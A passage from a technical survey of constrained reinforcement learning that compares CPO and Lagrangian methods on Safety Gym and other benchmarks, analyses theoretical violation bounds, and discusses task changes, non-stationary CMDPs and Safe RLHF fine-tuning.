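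Lu and Lin start from *dual descent*, which solves a regularised problem almost completely for each multiplier before updating the multiplier. This gives a guarantee for a single policy, but the repeated solving is slow. They replace each solve with a single natural gradient step and prove that the policy still tracks the changing solution closely enough for the guarantee to hold. They also extend the last-iterate guarantee to linear function approximation, under weaker assumptions than earlier work.

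A guarantee for only the final policy does not bound violations earlier in training. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out that a bound on all sufficiently late policies would also bound the regret without cancellation. For example, if the violation at every update k is at most C/√k, the violation regret over K updates is at most 2C√K.

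### What a neural network policy breaks

The zero-gap theorem assumes the agent can use any random policy. If the robot at the fork could use only deterministic policies, its best feasible return would be 4, but the minimum of D would still be 6, leaving a gap of 2. Neural networks for continuous control often output only the mean and variance of a normal distribution. Such a policy cannot steer sharply left half the time and sharply right the other half without often driving between the two. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most policy networks in the literature are therefore not universal approximators of distributions.

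Their extension to parametrised policies assumes that the network can match any policy to within ε in every state, where ε is the summed absolute difference in action probabilities. They bound the resulting loss in the dual value by a multiple of ε/(1−γ), but the printed bound appears to be missing another factor of 1/(1−γ). For example, suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it leaves a room for good, and every policy its network can represent leaves by accident with probability 0.5% per step. With γ = 0.99 and a constraint that never binds, ε is 0.01 and the printed bound allows a loss of 1, but the best return falls by about 33, from 100 to about 67.

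Errors in the estimated values are just as serious. For policies that are linear in a set of features, Ding and colleagues' violation bound includes error terms that do not shrink with more updates. With two actions, γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1, if the fitted action values have a root-mean-square error of only 0.01, the bound allows an average violation of about 8.5, although action values can be as high as 100.

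Xu and colleagues prove a theorem for a neural network with one hidden layer, where training changes only that layer's weights. The approximation error in the violation bound scales as m^{−1/8}/(1−γ)^{2.5} for a layer of width m, so halving it requires a layer 256 times as wide. At m = 128 and γ = 0.99, the expression is about 54,000 before constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem does not cover the networks in their experiments, which had two hidden layers of width 128.

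Paternain and colleagues' convergence proof also requires a learning algorithm that, for every multiplier, gets within a fixed error of the best possible value of the Lagrangian. PPO has no such guarantee, and in Spoor and colleagues' experiments it evidently missed better policies for the hopping robot.

The exploration results depend on the agent returning to the same states often enough to estimate what each action does there. A robot with continuous positions and speeds almost never returns to exactly the same state. Its network must generalise from nearby states, and the proofs for finite tables do not bound the error this introduces.

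## How well constraints hold when one task is trained alone

CPO kept costs closer to their limits than a primal-dual method did in the 2017 experiments that introduced it. On a harder benchmark two years later, the ranking was reversed. In more recent comparisons, methods with a learned multiplier usually finish training with costs near the limit, but they often earn much less reward than other methods, and some exceed the limit for long stretches of training.

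### Circles, apples and bombs

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running around a large circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it earns 10 for each green apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each red bomb. They used a point mass and a four-legged "ant" in both tasks, and a simple humanoid only in Circle.

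| Task | Cost limit | Steps per episode | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 15 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 10 |

The primal-dual baseline had the same trust region, network and line search as CPO, but it weighted cost with a multiplier that started at zero and changed by 0.01 times the violation at each update. Few later comparisons separate the weighting rule from the rest of the algorithm so clearly.

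CPO brought the cost to the limit and held it near there on all five tasks. The primal-dual method usually ended with a feasible policy but often overshot or undershot the limit during training. Its clearest failure was on Ant-Circle, where the cost stayed roughly within the limit until about update 350, then spiked when the ant learned to run. Before then, the ant had been too clumsy to leave the strip, which kept the cost low and left the multiplier far too small for an ant that could run. An excess of 20 over the limit would raise the multiplier by only 0.2 per update.

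Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point robot within its limits but substantially reduced its return. The multiplier could hardly fall with the step size Achiam and colleagues used, although they point out that a user might hope to start high and let it fall as needed. Cost is never negative, so on Point-Circle the multiplier drops by at most 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 per update and needs at least 20,000 updates to reach zero. The experiment therefore shows the harm of a very large, nearly fixed penalty, and a moderately high starting value might do better.

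Fixed penalties were either too low or too high when Achiam and colleagues trained the ant on the Circle task using TRPO. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the ant maximised reward but incurred massive costs. With a penalty of 5, it minimised cost but never learned to earn any reward. CPO found a workable penalty by itself.

Except on Point-Gather, the published curves show the shaped cost, which is the true cost plus the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. The shaped curves therefore overstate how often the robots were unsafe, and part of the spike on Ant-Circle may be predicted danger. In a separate test that plotted the true cost, shaping generally helped CPO stay within the limit, and CPO nearly met the limit even without shaping. That test did not include the primal-dual method.

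### Safety Gym reverses the ranking

Joshua Achiam, CPO's first author, also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper, so its unfavourable results for CPO did not come from a rival group. Ray and colleagues used 18 constrained tasks, in which a point robot, a car or a quadruped had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, with hazards at one of two densities. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They trained each method with three seeds, for 10 million steps on the point and car and 100 million on the quadruped.

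The table shows averages over all 18 tasks, with each result divided by unconstrained PPO's result on the same task. The violation is how far the final policy's cost exceeds the limit, and the last column is the average cost per step over all of training.

| Method | Return | Final violation | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
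| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost, while both Lagrangian methods removed at least 97% and incurred less than half as much cost as CPO during training. CPO earned more than twice their return, but Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that satisfies it.

This rule can reward a robot for doing nothing. On the six quadruped tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian had 0.054. CPO reached 0.552, but its violation was slightly larger than that of unconstrained PPO. No constrained method learned to walk both usefully and safely. The point robot is better evidence that a constraint can hold without ruining the task, because TRPO-Lagrangian kept 57% of PPO's return on it with 1.4% of PPO's violation.

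Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and infer that their tasks are harder than the earlier ones. The layout changes in every episode, which probably makes cost harder to predict. Ray and colleagues also left out the failure predictor that Achiam and colleagues used for cost shaping, so CPO lost a safety margin. The missing margin is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since CPO nearly satisfied its constraints without shaping in Achiam and colleagues' 2017 experiments. The trust region cannot explain the gap between CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, because both methods use one.

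How each method sets its multiplier may also matter. Suppose the gradient estimates are biased, so that the true cost always ends up 10 above what CPO predicts. CPO computes a new multiplier at each update and repeats the error, so its cost can settle well above the limit. A learned multiplier keeps rising as long as the measured cost exceeds the limit, even if the gradients are biased. This slow accumulation caused the spike on Ant-Circle, but it can also correct a persistent error that CPO cannot.

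Neither set of experiments settles which family is better in general. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that their results may not show its best performance. They also note that methods that learn only from fresh data must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them, which limits how far any of these methods can reduce cost during training.

### Recent results on similar tasks

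Papers that propose a new algorithm often rerun older ones on Safety-Gymnasium. *KFCPO* (2025), which introduces a faster approximation of CPO's update, took its baselines and default settings from OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. On the point robot's goal task, CPO earned the most reward, but its average cost of 28.05 was above the limit. The Lagrangian methods stayed within the limit. The new method had a cost of 21.46 and earned 50% more reward than TRPO-Lagrangian and 125% more than PPO-Lagrangian.

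Those percentages imply that TRPO-Lagrangian's return was about 50% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's. Its lead was similar on Safety Gym's point tasks, with normalised returns of 0.565 and 0.348. Both methods adjust a multiplier by the same principle, so the difference probably comes from how they update the policy. Much of the apparent difference between rules for adjusting the multiplier may therefore come from the difference between PPO and TRPO.

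*SteinGate* (2026) found the Lagrangian methods less reliable. In its Safety-Gymnasium experiments, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian both stayed above the limit for sustained periods. PCPO, the trust-region method that projects each update back onto the constraint, also exceeded the limit noticeably. In the *CSPO* experiments described earlier, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit by at most 5.5. All three papers used these algorithms as baselines for their own methods, so there was less reason to tune the baselines carefully.

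The kind of constraint can matter as much as the algorithm. *OmniPiano* (2026) trained two to four robot hands to play the piano on six tasks, for 5 million steps each. When the constraint limited the range of the joints, CPO and an on-policy version of CRPO reduced cost without losing reward or key-press accuracy relative to PPO. When the constraint limited power, the constrained methods still reduced cost, but the hands played worse. Pressing keys always takes some power but perhaps seldom requires an extreme joint angle, which would explain why only the power limit hurt playing.

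### Eight tasks at three levels of difficulty

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, ran a much larger comparison by moving the simulation onto graphics processors. They used eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty, for a total of 24 versions. In three tasks, a point robot must reach goals, push a block or drive in a circle. In two more, a humanoid must keep to a speed limit or move beneath a low ceiling. In the other three, a two-legged walker must avoid stepping in hazards, a six-legged robot must walk with some feet off the ground, and a two-link arm must reach for a target.

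The benchmark trained every method for 500 million steps with ten seeds and a cost limit of 25, then measured the final policy over 128 episodes. It includes FOCOPS as its trust-region method but omits CPO. FOCOPS adjusts its Lagrange multiplier gradually, as primal-dual methods do, so the results cannot show whether recalculating the multiplier at each update, as CPO does, would have worked better. P3O, also in the benchmark, penalises predicted cost above the limit and increases the penalty coefficient while violations continue.

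The table shows the number of versions on which each method's average cost was below 25, and the number on which it was at most 27.5, which allows a 10% tolerance. The last column shows the number of versions on which the method earned the most reward among the methods with an average cost below 25.

| Method | Cost below 25 | Cost at most 27.5 | Highest safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 24 | 2 |
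| PID multiplier | 19 | 24 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 23 | 6 |
| P3O | 17 | 22 | 8 |
| CRPO | 14 | 21 | 3 |
| Unconstrained PPO | 3 | 3 | 2 |

For most purposes, PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version were equally safe at the end of training. All five of the PID version's failures had costs between 25.2 and 26.5, so PPO-Lagrangian looks clearly safer only when the tolerance is left out. CRPO's largest misses were on the humanoid's speed limit, with costs of 29 to 36.

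The count of highest rewards can also be misleading. On the hardest six-legged task, P3O won with a reward of 0.1, while unconstrained PPO earned 15.6. PPO won two versions because it met the limit without being constrained. The rewards and costs on individual tasks are more informative, so the entries below give each reward with its cost in brackets.

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID multiplier | FOCOPS |
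|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point goal, level 1 | 36.6 (100.4) | 34.3 (24.9) | 34.0 (24.9) | 37.2 (25.1) |
| Point goal, level 2 | 30.0 (97.3) | 16.7 (7.3) | 25.6 (25.3) | 73.3 (24.6) |
| Point push, level 1 | 64.5 (227.7) | 26.6 (17.6) | 17.2 (19.9) | 64.3 (24.4) |
| Humanoid speed, level 1 | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,443 (12.0) | 2,416 (14.3) | 228 (3.1) |
| Six-legged walk, level 1 | 16.8 (59.5) | 15.5 (9.6) | 15.4 (12.4) | 0.4 (1.6) |

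On the easiest goal task, the Lagrangian methods cut the cost by three quarters and lost only about 7% of the reward. At level 2, PPO-Lagrangian lost almost half the reward, and its cost was less than half the permitted limit. FOCOPS got more than twice as much reward as unconstrained PPO at that level, so a safe policy can achieve a higher return than PPO does. But FOCOPS barely learned to move the humanoid or the six-legged robot, so its low costs on those tasks don't show that it learned to avoid danger.

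Tuning changes how the algorithms rank. The main experiments used a PPO clip of 0.3, a default from an earlier simulator, where it was chosen for unconstrained locomotion. In shorter runs with three seeds, reducing the clip to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward on the easiest pushing task from 25.3 to 81.2, with a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS, which doesn't use the clip, reached a reward of 50.3 in runs of the same length. Its reward also improved when Tomilin and colleagues weakened its KL penalty, reaching 71.2 after a full-length run. FOCOPS's advantage on this task therefore came mostly from the settings. Costs were much less sensitive to the settings than rewards were, and stayed close to 25 under most settings on both point-robot tasks in the sweep.

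Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15 and 35. It adapted to both, but lowering the limit by 10 reduced reward much more than raising it by 10 increased it. This is expected if the best return is a concave function of the limit, as the zero-gap theorem implies.

Tomilin and colleagues tried an off-policy Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic on four tasks, and it met the cost limit on all of them. On two it was far too cautious, with costs of 5.4 and 0.4. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite problem, in which unsafe policies looked safe because their costs were underestimated. The results probably differ because Tomilin and colleagues update the multiplier from measured episode costs, so it still responds to violations when the cost estimates are biased.

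Camera images made the tasks much harder. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from images, even without a constraint. On the other three, the agents earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit. The results in the tables come from agents that received joint positions, speeds and distance readings, so they probably overstate how well the methods would work on a robot that relies on a camera.

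Tomilin and colleagues ran every method 20 times on the easiest level of each task to find out how many seeds a comparison needs. The 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the mean with three seeds and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. Safety Gym's averages are more reliable than its three seeds suggest because they cover 18 tasks, but its results for individual tasks are weak evidence.

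The same algorithm can behave differently in different implementations. Tomilin and colleagues compared their PPO-Lagrangian with OmniSafe's on closely matched versions of a task in which an ant has a speed limit, using ten seeds each. Both reached a reward near 3,000 with costs oscillating around 25, but Tomilin and colleagues' version levelled off after about 1 million steps instead of 1.9 million and exceeded the limit by less. Implementation differences like these may explain some of the disagreement between papers about violations.

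### Violations before the final policy

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark papers compare only the return and cost of the final policy. The CRAX tables do the same, but Tomilin and colleagues separately measured violations throughout training for four methods at level 1. They averaged violation regret over the length of training and divided it by the limit, so with a limit of 25, a score of 0.5 means an average excess of 12.5.

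P3O had the largest violations on every task except the circle. On the humanoid speed-limit task, its average excess was more than 25, although its final cost was a safe 19.3. The violations may be because its penalty is weak early in training. The penalty coefficient starts at 0.01 and rises by 10% at a time, so it takes 49 increases to reach 1. P3O also learned fastest on average, and some of that speed probably came from the weak early penalty.

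The PID multiplier violated the constraint less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit. The two methods earned similar rewards on several tasks at the end of training, so the final results don't show the controller's full benefit. All four methods violated the constraint noticeably when the point robot had to push a block or drive in a circle. None of them did on the walker's path or under the humanoid's ceiling, but unconstrained PPO also finished within those limits.

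Whether such violations matter depends on where training takes place. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) uses the term safe convergence for cases where only the final policy has to be feasible, such as training in simulation. But the paper argues that staying away from the constraint limit early in training can improve the final policy even then. A policy that reaches the limit too soon may get stuck at a poor solution there, or oscillate around the limit and violate the constraint when training ends.

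Their algorithm, C3PO, therefore penalises any update that uses more than a set fraction of the gap between the current cost and the limit. With a limit of 25, a current cost of 5 and a fraction of one half, the forecast cost can rise to 15 without a penalty, then to 20 and 22.5 over the next two updates. If the fraction is 1, the penalty is the same as P3O's. Milosevic and colleagues report that C3PO performs better and enforces constraints more tightly than existing on-policy methods. This suggests that P3O's early violations are not needed to reach a good final policy.

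### Fine-tuning language models

Safe convergence may also be enough when fine-tuning a language model to avoid harmful answers, because nobody has to act on the answers it gives during training. Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies a learned multiplier to this problem. People compare pairs of answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. One model learns to predict helpfulness, which serves as the reward, and another learns to predict harm, which serves as the cost. PPO then fine-tunes the language model while the multiplier rises or falls with the average predicted cost.

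Unlike a count of hazard steps, this cost can be negative. Harmful answers score above zero and harmless ones below, so a limit on the average cost lets harmless answers offset harmful ones. Nine answers that score −1 and one that scores +9 average zero, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is seriously harmful. The multiplier also responds only to predicted harm, so if the cost model mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one, the multiplier may fall when it should rise, as it does when an off-policy method underestimates cost.

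## What a change of task does to each update

When the task changes, the learner keeps its policy and its two *critics*, the networks that predict future reward and future cost. A primal-dual method also keeps its Lagrange multiplier, and an optimiser such as Adam keeps running averages of past gradients. All of these fit the old task. CPO has no multiplier to carry over because it calculates a new one at every update, but a sudden rise in cost can leave it with no step within its trust region that satisfies the constraint. A primal-dual method can always take a step, but its multiplier may give cost the wrong weight for many updates.

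### Policies, critics and optimisers from the old task

A policy that has trained for a long time often tries few alternatives. If the robot at the single fork turns left 99% of the time, about three in five batches of 50 episodes contain no right turn. The learner gets no new evidence about the right branch from those batches, even if the change of task has made it the better one.

An old cost critic can also be wrong about which actions are costly. Suppose the hazards at the fork switch sides, so that the left branch now costs 10 and the right branch 40, while the rewards stay the same. If the advantages come entirely from the old critics, left still has a cost advantage of +15 instead of the correct −15. With ν = 0.2, PPO-Lagrangian scores left at 2 − 0.2 × 15 = −1, when the correct score is +5, and makes right turns more likely. A robot that tosses a fair coin still has a cost return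 of 25, exactly at its limit, so the switch can't be detected from the average cost before this update.

Advantage estimates mix critic predictions with observed costs, and the mix determines how long the error lasts. For the four-legged robot and the humanoid, Achiam and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.995 and a mixing parameter of 0.5 for cost. With these values, a new hazard ten steps after an action contributes less than 0.1% of its cost to that action's estimated advantage until the critic learns to predict that cost. With a mixing parameter of 1, it would contribute 95%. The lower value corrected the overestimated cost gradients mentioned earlier, but it could slow adaptation to a new task.

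Adam can make the first steps after a change of task too large. It divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, and with the usual settings the second average changes much more slowly. If a steady gradient becomes ten times larger, the tenth step after the change is almost five times the normal size. PPO takes many gradient steps per batch, so this can happen within the first update, although stopping early when the KL divergence passes a threshold limits how far the policy moves. CPO's policy step does not use these averages.

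### When one CPO update cannot restore feasibility

CPO measures the current violation c from the new episodes, so it detects a jump in average cost in the first batch. But the policy that collected this batch was trained to be feasible only on the old task. Proposition 2, the bound on each step, compares two policies in the same environment, so it does not cover any violation in this first batch.

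The bound may not cover the next policy either. Proposition 2 applies only if some policy in the trust region satisfies the estimated cost constraint. When c exceeds √(2δ·bᵀH⁻¹b), the approximate problem has no such policy, and CPO takes the recovery step, which ignores reward. Each full recovery step lowers the forecast cost by √(2δ·bᵀH⁻¹b), so the number of updates needed to return to the limit is roughly

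$$n\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\delta\;b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}.$$

In the earlier two-parameter example, a recovery step lowers the forecast cost by 0.2. If a task change leaves c at 1.5, the formula gives 7.5 steps. CPO would take seven recovery steps, which would lower the forecast reward by 1.4, and then remove the last 0.1 of violation in an ordinary update. The violations at the start of these eight updates add up to 6.4. A jump twice as large would take about twice as many updates but almost quadruple this total, because the extra updates have the largest violations. Quadrupling δ would halve the number of updates but make the forecasts less reliable.

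This count follows from the recovery formula, but Achiam and colleagues neither state nor test it. It assumes a single constraint, accurate estimates, full steps that pass the line search, and constant b and H. It also assumes that the new task has a feasible policy, since without one, recovery can continue indefinitely.

A critic from the previous task makes the count optimistic. The recovery formula always uses the whole trust region, however small the estimated cost gradient is, so a poor estimate produces a full-sized step in a poor direction. The line search cannot detect this error because it relies on the same advantage estimates. A failure predictor from the previous task, which CPO uses for cost shaping, is less dangerous in one respect, because it only adds to the cost and so cannot hide a real cost. But it can still steer the robot away from places that are now safe.

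CPO adjusts more easily to a change that makes the task much safer. If every policy in the trust region has a cost below the limit, CPO drops the cost constraint from that update and takes the same step as TRPO. The multiplier is then zero from the first update after the change.

### A multiplier that starts too low or too high

Two invented cases illustrate the delay in a primal-dual method. Both use a multiplier step size of 0.01 and a cost limit of 25.

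In the first case, the old task was harmless and left the multiplier at 0, but the new task needs a multiplier of 2. If the cost return stays at 75, each update adds 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, so the multiplier takes 4 updates to reach 2. The cost return would probably start to fall sooner, as the multiplier grows, and this would slow the multiplier's growth. The violation also continues after the multiplier reaches 2, because the policy still has to change. The delay is longer for small violations. With a cost return of 35, the multiplier would take 20 updates to reach 2.

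In the second case, the old task was dangerous and left the multiplier at 3, but in the new task the cost return is only 5. Each update subtracts 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, so the multiplier takes 15 updates to reach 0. Until then the agent is overcautious and gives up reward to avoid costs that the limit would allow. The multiplier falls more slowly when the limit is lower. With a limit of 1, as on Point-Circle, it would take at least 300 updates to reach 0.

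If the two changes happen one after the other, the delays contribute 4 × 50 = 200 units of cost above the limit and 15 × 20 = 300 below it. The signed sum is −100, which counts as no violation, but the violation regret is 200.

A PID multiplier shortens the first delay more than the second. A proportional gain of 0.04 would add 2 to the multiplier as soon as the cost return reached 75. In the second case it would subtract only 0.8, and the multiplier would still take about 11 updates to reach zero. Resetting the multiplier to zero at every task change would remove the second delay but cause the first whenever the new task needs a positive multiplier.

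Changing only the reward can also make the multiplier wrong. If each goal at the fork becomes worth twice as much, the optimal multiplier doubles from 0.133 to 0.267, although the hazards and the limit stay the same. Stooke and colleagues' gradient scaling should cancel a uniform change like this one, but not a change to which actions earn reward.

The evidence for these multiplier delays comes mostly from single tasks. Yang and colleagues, in their paper on preemptive penalties, describe the lag as hysteresis, meaning that the multiplier cannot jump to the required value when a violation occurs. Achiam and colleagues saw a low multiplier fail to keep up when the ant learned to run. They point out that starting with a high multiplier does not solve this, because it may have fallen by the time the agent learns a new and more dangerous behaviour. Experiments on sequences of tasks have measured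 cost spikes at task boundaries, but a spike alone does not show whether the policy, the critics or the multiplier caused it.

### Restarts and variation budgets

Theoretical work on changing tasks bounds the total loss over many episodes instead of following individual updates. It usually measures *dynamic regret*, the reward lost relative to the best feasible policy for each episode's own task. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) notes that dynamic regret cannot be bounded in the worst case without further assumptions. The usual assumption is a *variation budget* B, which limits the sum of all changes in rewards, costs and transition probabilities from one episode to the next. The budget can cover slow drift or a few sudden switches.

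*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2022) gave the first such bounds for learning a CMDP in which rewards, costs and transitions all change. Its algorithm, PROPD-PPO, updates the policy in the same exponential form as natural policy gradient primal-dual. It resets the policy to uniform over actions and the critics to zero at regular intervals, and discards old data on a separate schedule. These *restarts* prevent outdated experience from accumulating, and the uniform policy makes the agent explore the new environment.

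For finite problems with a known margin of feasibility, the policy restarts every (K/B)^{2/3} episodes, where K is the total number of episodes and B also includes the total change in the optimal policies. With a million episodes and B = 8, that is every 2,500 episodes, or 400 restarts. Faster drift requires more frequent restarts. The schedule needs no signal that the task has changed, but it also restarts the policy when nothing has changed. Each restart would make a physical robot act at random again, which could be dangerous.

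PROPD-PPO never resets the multiplier. Ding and Lavaei control it in one of two ways, depending on what the user knows:

- If every episode's task has a policy with a cost return at least ξ below its limit, and the user knows ξ, the algorithm caps the multiplier at 2H/ξ, where H is the number of steps per episode. With 1,000 steps and ξ = 15, the cap is about 133, a thousand times the optimal multiplier at the fork. The cap makes the proof work, but it would hardly shorten the second delay described above.
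- If each task merely has a feasible policy, the algorithm makes the multiplier decay a little at every update, as in the regularised methods described earlier. The user must then know how much the costs and transitions change between restarts. The algorithm adds an allowance for this change to its estimates, so that a large multiplier cannot magnify their errors. Ding and Lavaei suggest this version for areas such as energy supply, where forecasts of demand are often available.

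Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) proposed Non-stationary Triple-Q in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*. The algorithm learns action values without building a model of the environment, and resets these values and its visit counts at the start of each block of episodes. Its multiplier is a *virtual queue*, a running total of past violations plus a safety margin, which changes once per block. The margin grows with the drift and shrinks with the number of episodes.

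When the budget is unknown, a second algorithm runs on top of the first. It tries guesses of B for several hundred or thousand episodes at a time and learns which work best. Wei and colleagues also give each guess a small credit that depends on how well it met the constraint, because giving no credit whenever a guess led to a violation would treat small and large violations alike.

The table shows how the bounds for finite problems grow with K and B, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem.

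| Method | Lost reward | Signed violation | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROPD-PPO, strictly feasible tasks | K^{2/3}B^{1/3} | K^{2/3}B^{1/3} | B and the margin ξ |
| PROPD-PPO, feasible tasks | K^{3/4}B^{1/3} | K^{3/4}B^{1/3} | B and the drift between restarts |
| Triple-Q, known budget | K^{4/5}B^{1/3} | 0 for large K | B and a bound on the drift in each block |
| Triple-Q, unknown budget | K^{8/9}B^{1/3} | 0 for large K | ξ |

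For feasible tasks, PROPD-PPO can also reduce the lost reward to K^{2/3}B^{1/3} if the user accepts a violation of K^{5/6}B^{1/3}. Both papers extend their results to very large state spaces where the rewards, costs and transitions are linear in known features.

If the total drift B stays fixed, halving PROPD-PPO's bound on average violation for strictly feasible tasks takes eight times as many episodes. Halving Triple-Q's bound on average lost reward takes 32 times as many episodes if the budget is known and 512 times as many if it is not. If the environment keeps changing at a constant rate, B grows in proportion to K, and none of these bounds on lost reward guarantees that the average will improve.

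The zero in the table is also a weaker guarantee than it looks. It refers to the signed sum, so overcautious behavior in one period can cancel dangerous behavior in another. Even with a known budget of 1, a margin of 1, and only two states, two actions and two steps per episode, the theorem's printed condition is not met until the number of episodes, K, exceeds 10⁴⁰. Such constants are seldom tight, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for training runs of realistic length.

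For finite problems, Wei and colleagues also assume that the drift in each block is at most B divided by the number of blocks, so the drift must be spread almost evenly. A single abrupt change of task violates this assumption because it puts the whole budget in one block. Their version for linear features does not need the assumption. In a small simulated grid world that changed over time, Triple-Q learned to satisfy the constraint, while an algorithm for changing tasks without constraints and one for fixed tasks with constraints both failed.

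### Short disturbances and lasting changes

*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) bounds violation regret instead of the signed sum. It measures change by *corruption*, the summed distance between each episode's average rewards or costs and the best fixed reference values. Over T episodes with corruption C, the lost reward and the violation regret are each at most of order √T + C, ignoring logarithms.

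Corruption and variation budgets suit different kinds of change. Suppose the cost of one action rises by 0.5 halfway through 10,000 episodes and stays there. The variation is 0.5, but the corruption is 2,500, because no fixed reference value fits both halves. If the cost rises for only ten episodes and then returns to normal, the variation is 1 and the corruption is 5. The bound from Stradi and colleagues is therefore useful for brief disturbances, such as a faulty sensor, but much less useful for a permanent change of task.

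Their algorithm widens its confidence intervals to allow for corruption. When C is unknown, another algorithm runs several copies with different guesses of C and learns which to follow. Both require the transition probabilities to stay the same, so they don't cover changes such as a worn wheel. Stradi and colleagues compare the learner with a single policy that satisfies the constraints on average over all episodes. Ding and Lavaei, like Wei and colleagues, compare theirs with a separate feasible policy for each episode, so the bounds on lost reward are not directly comparable.

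Any bound against this benchmark must depend to some extent on the amount of change. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Mannor and colleagues that no algorithm can keep both lost reward and violations sublinear if an adversary chooses the constraints. In the worst case, C grows in proportion to T, so the bound allows a constant violation per episode. For bandit problems, which have actions but no changing state, *Bandits in Flux* claims order-optimal bounds on dynamic regret and cumulative violation for an algorithm that doesn't know the drift in advance. That result does not cover a robot whose actions affect its next state.

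### Learning a starting policy across tasks

Resetting the policy to uniform discards anything the tasks have in common. *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret* (Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton, 2015) was an early attempt to keep this knowledge. Sublinear regret means that regret grows more slowly than the amount of experience. Achiam and colleagues object that each update contains an optimisation that takes too much computation for deep reinforcement learning, and that the method assumes safety constraints are linear in the policy parameters. A limit on expected cost is generally not linear. For the robot with two forks, for example, the cost return was 40pq, where p and q are action probabilities.

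Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn which policy to start from. Each task in the sequence gets M updates of CRPO, the method that switches between raising reward and lowering cost. A *meta-learner* then uses the result to choose the starting policy and step size for the next task. With exact action values, the bound on one task's violation is

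$$\frac{2}{\alpha M}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)\big]+\frac{4\alpha\,c_{\max}^2|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

where π₀ is the starting policy, π\* the optimal one, α the step size, c_max the largest reward or cost per step, and |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions. The same bound applies to lost reward. With the best step size, the bound is proportional to the square root of the divergence divided by M, so reducing the divergence to a quarter halves the bound.

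Carrying over the last policy can be a bad idea when the best policy changes sharply between tasks. Suppose the best policy at a fork turns left 90% of the time in one task and right 90% of the time in the next, and keeps alternating. A starting policy that turns each way half the time has a divergence of 0.37 from either one, while starting from the previous task's policy gives 1.76 and makes the bound about 2.2 times as large. If the task repeated unchanged, the previous policy would be the perfect start. If the old policy never takes an action that the new task requires, the divergence is infinite, so Khattar and colleagues require every starting policy to give each action at least a small probability.

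Over T tasks, they bound the average violation by a constant times

$$\left(\frac{T^{-1/2}+w+\hat D^2}{M}\right)^{1/2}.$$

Here w is the average error from using learned policies and estimated state distributions in place of the optimal ones, and D̂² is the average divergence between the learned policies and the best single starting policy. More tasks shrink the first term, but D̂² remains however long the sequence is, so there is little gain when the tasks are unrelated. The step size in this theorem depends on quantities from all T tasks, which are unknown at the start.

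A second version adapts the step size during the sequence and removes this requirement. Khattar and colleagues state that its bound shrinks faster as M grows, but the per-task expression behind the bound appears to contain a term that no starting policy can reduce. The stated rate does not include this term, which amounts to a violation of about 30,000/√M per task at γ = 0.99 and so falls below 1 only after about 900 million updates on each task.

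These bounds apply to the policy that CRPO returns at the end of each task, not to violations during training. They are also averages over tasks, so a cautious result on one task can offset an unsafe result on another.

Khattar and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks with randomly varied rewards and dynamics. On Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid with holes, the agent reached higher reward and fewer violations sooner with the learned start than with the alternatives, even though the tasks were not closely related. Averaging earlier policies worked poorly, even when tasks were similar. Unlike a plain average, the meta-learner gives each policy more weight in the states that policy visits often.

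They also compared these starting policies with one trained on a single other task, which directly tests carrying a policy over. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that must swing itself up, the carried-over policy earned higher reward but did not satisfy both cost limits. The learned starting policy satisfied both and reached high reward quickly. CRPO has no multiplier, so an outdated multiplier cannot explain the violations.

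## Training with a loose cost limit that tightens

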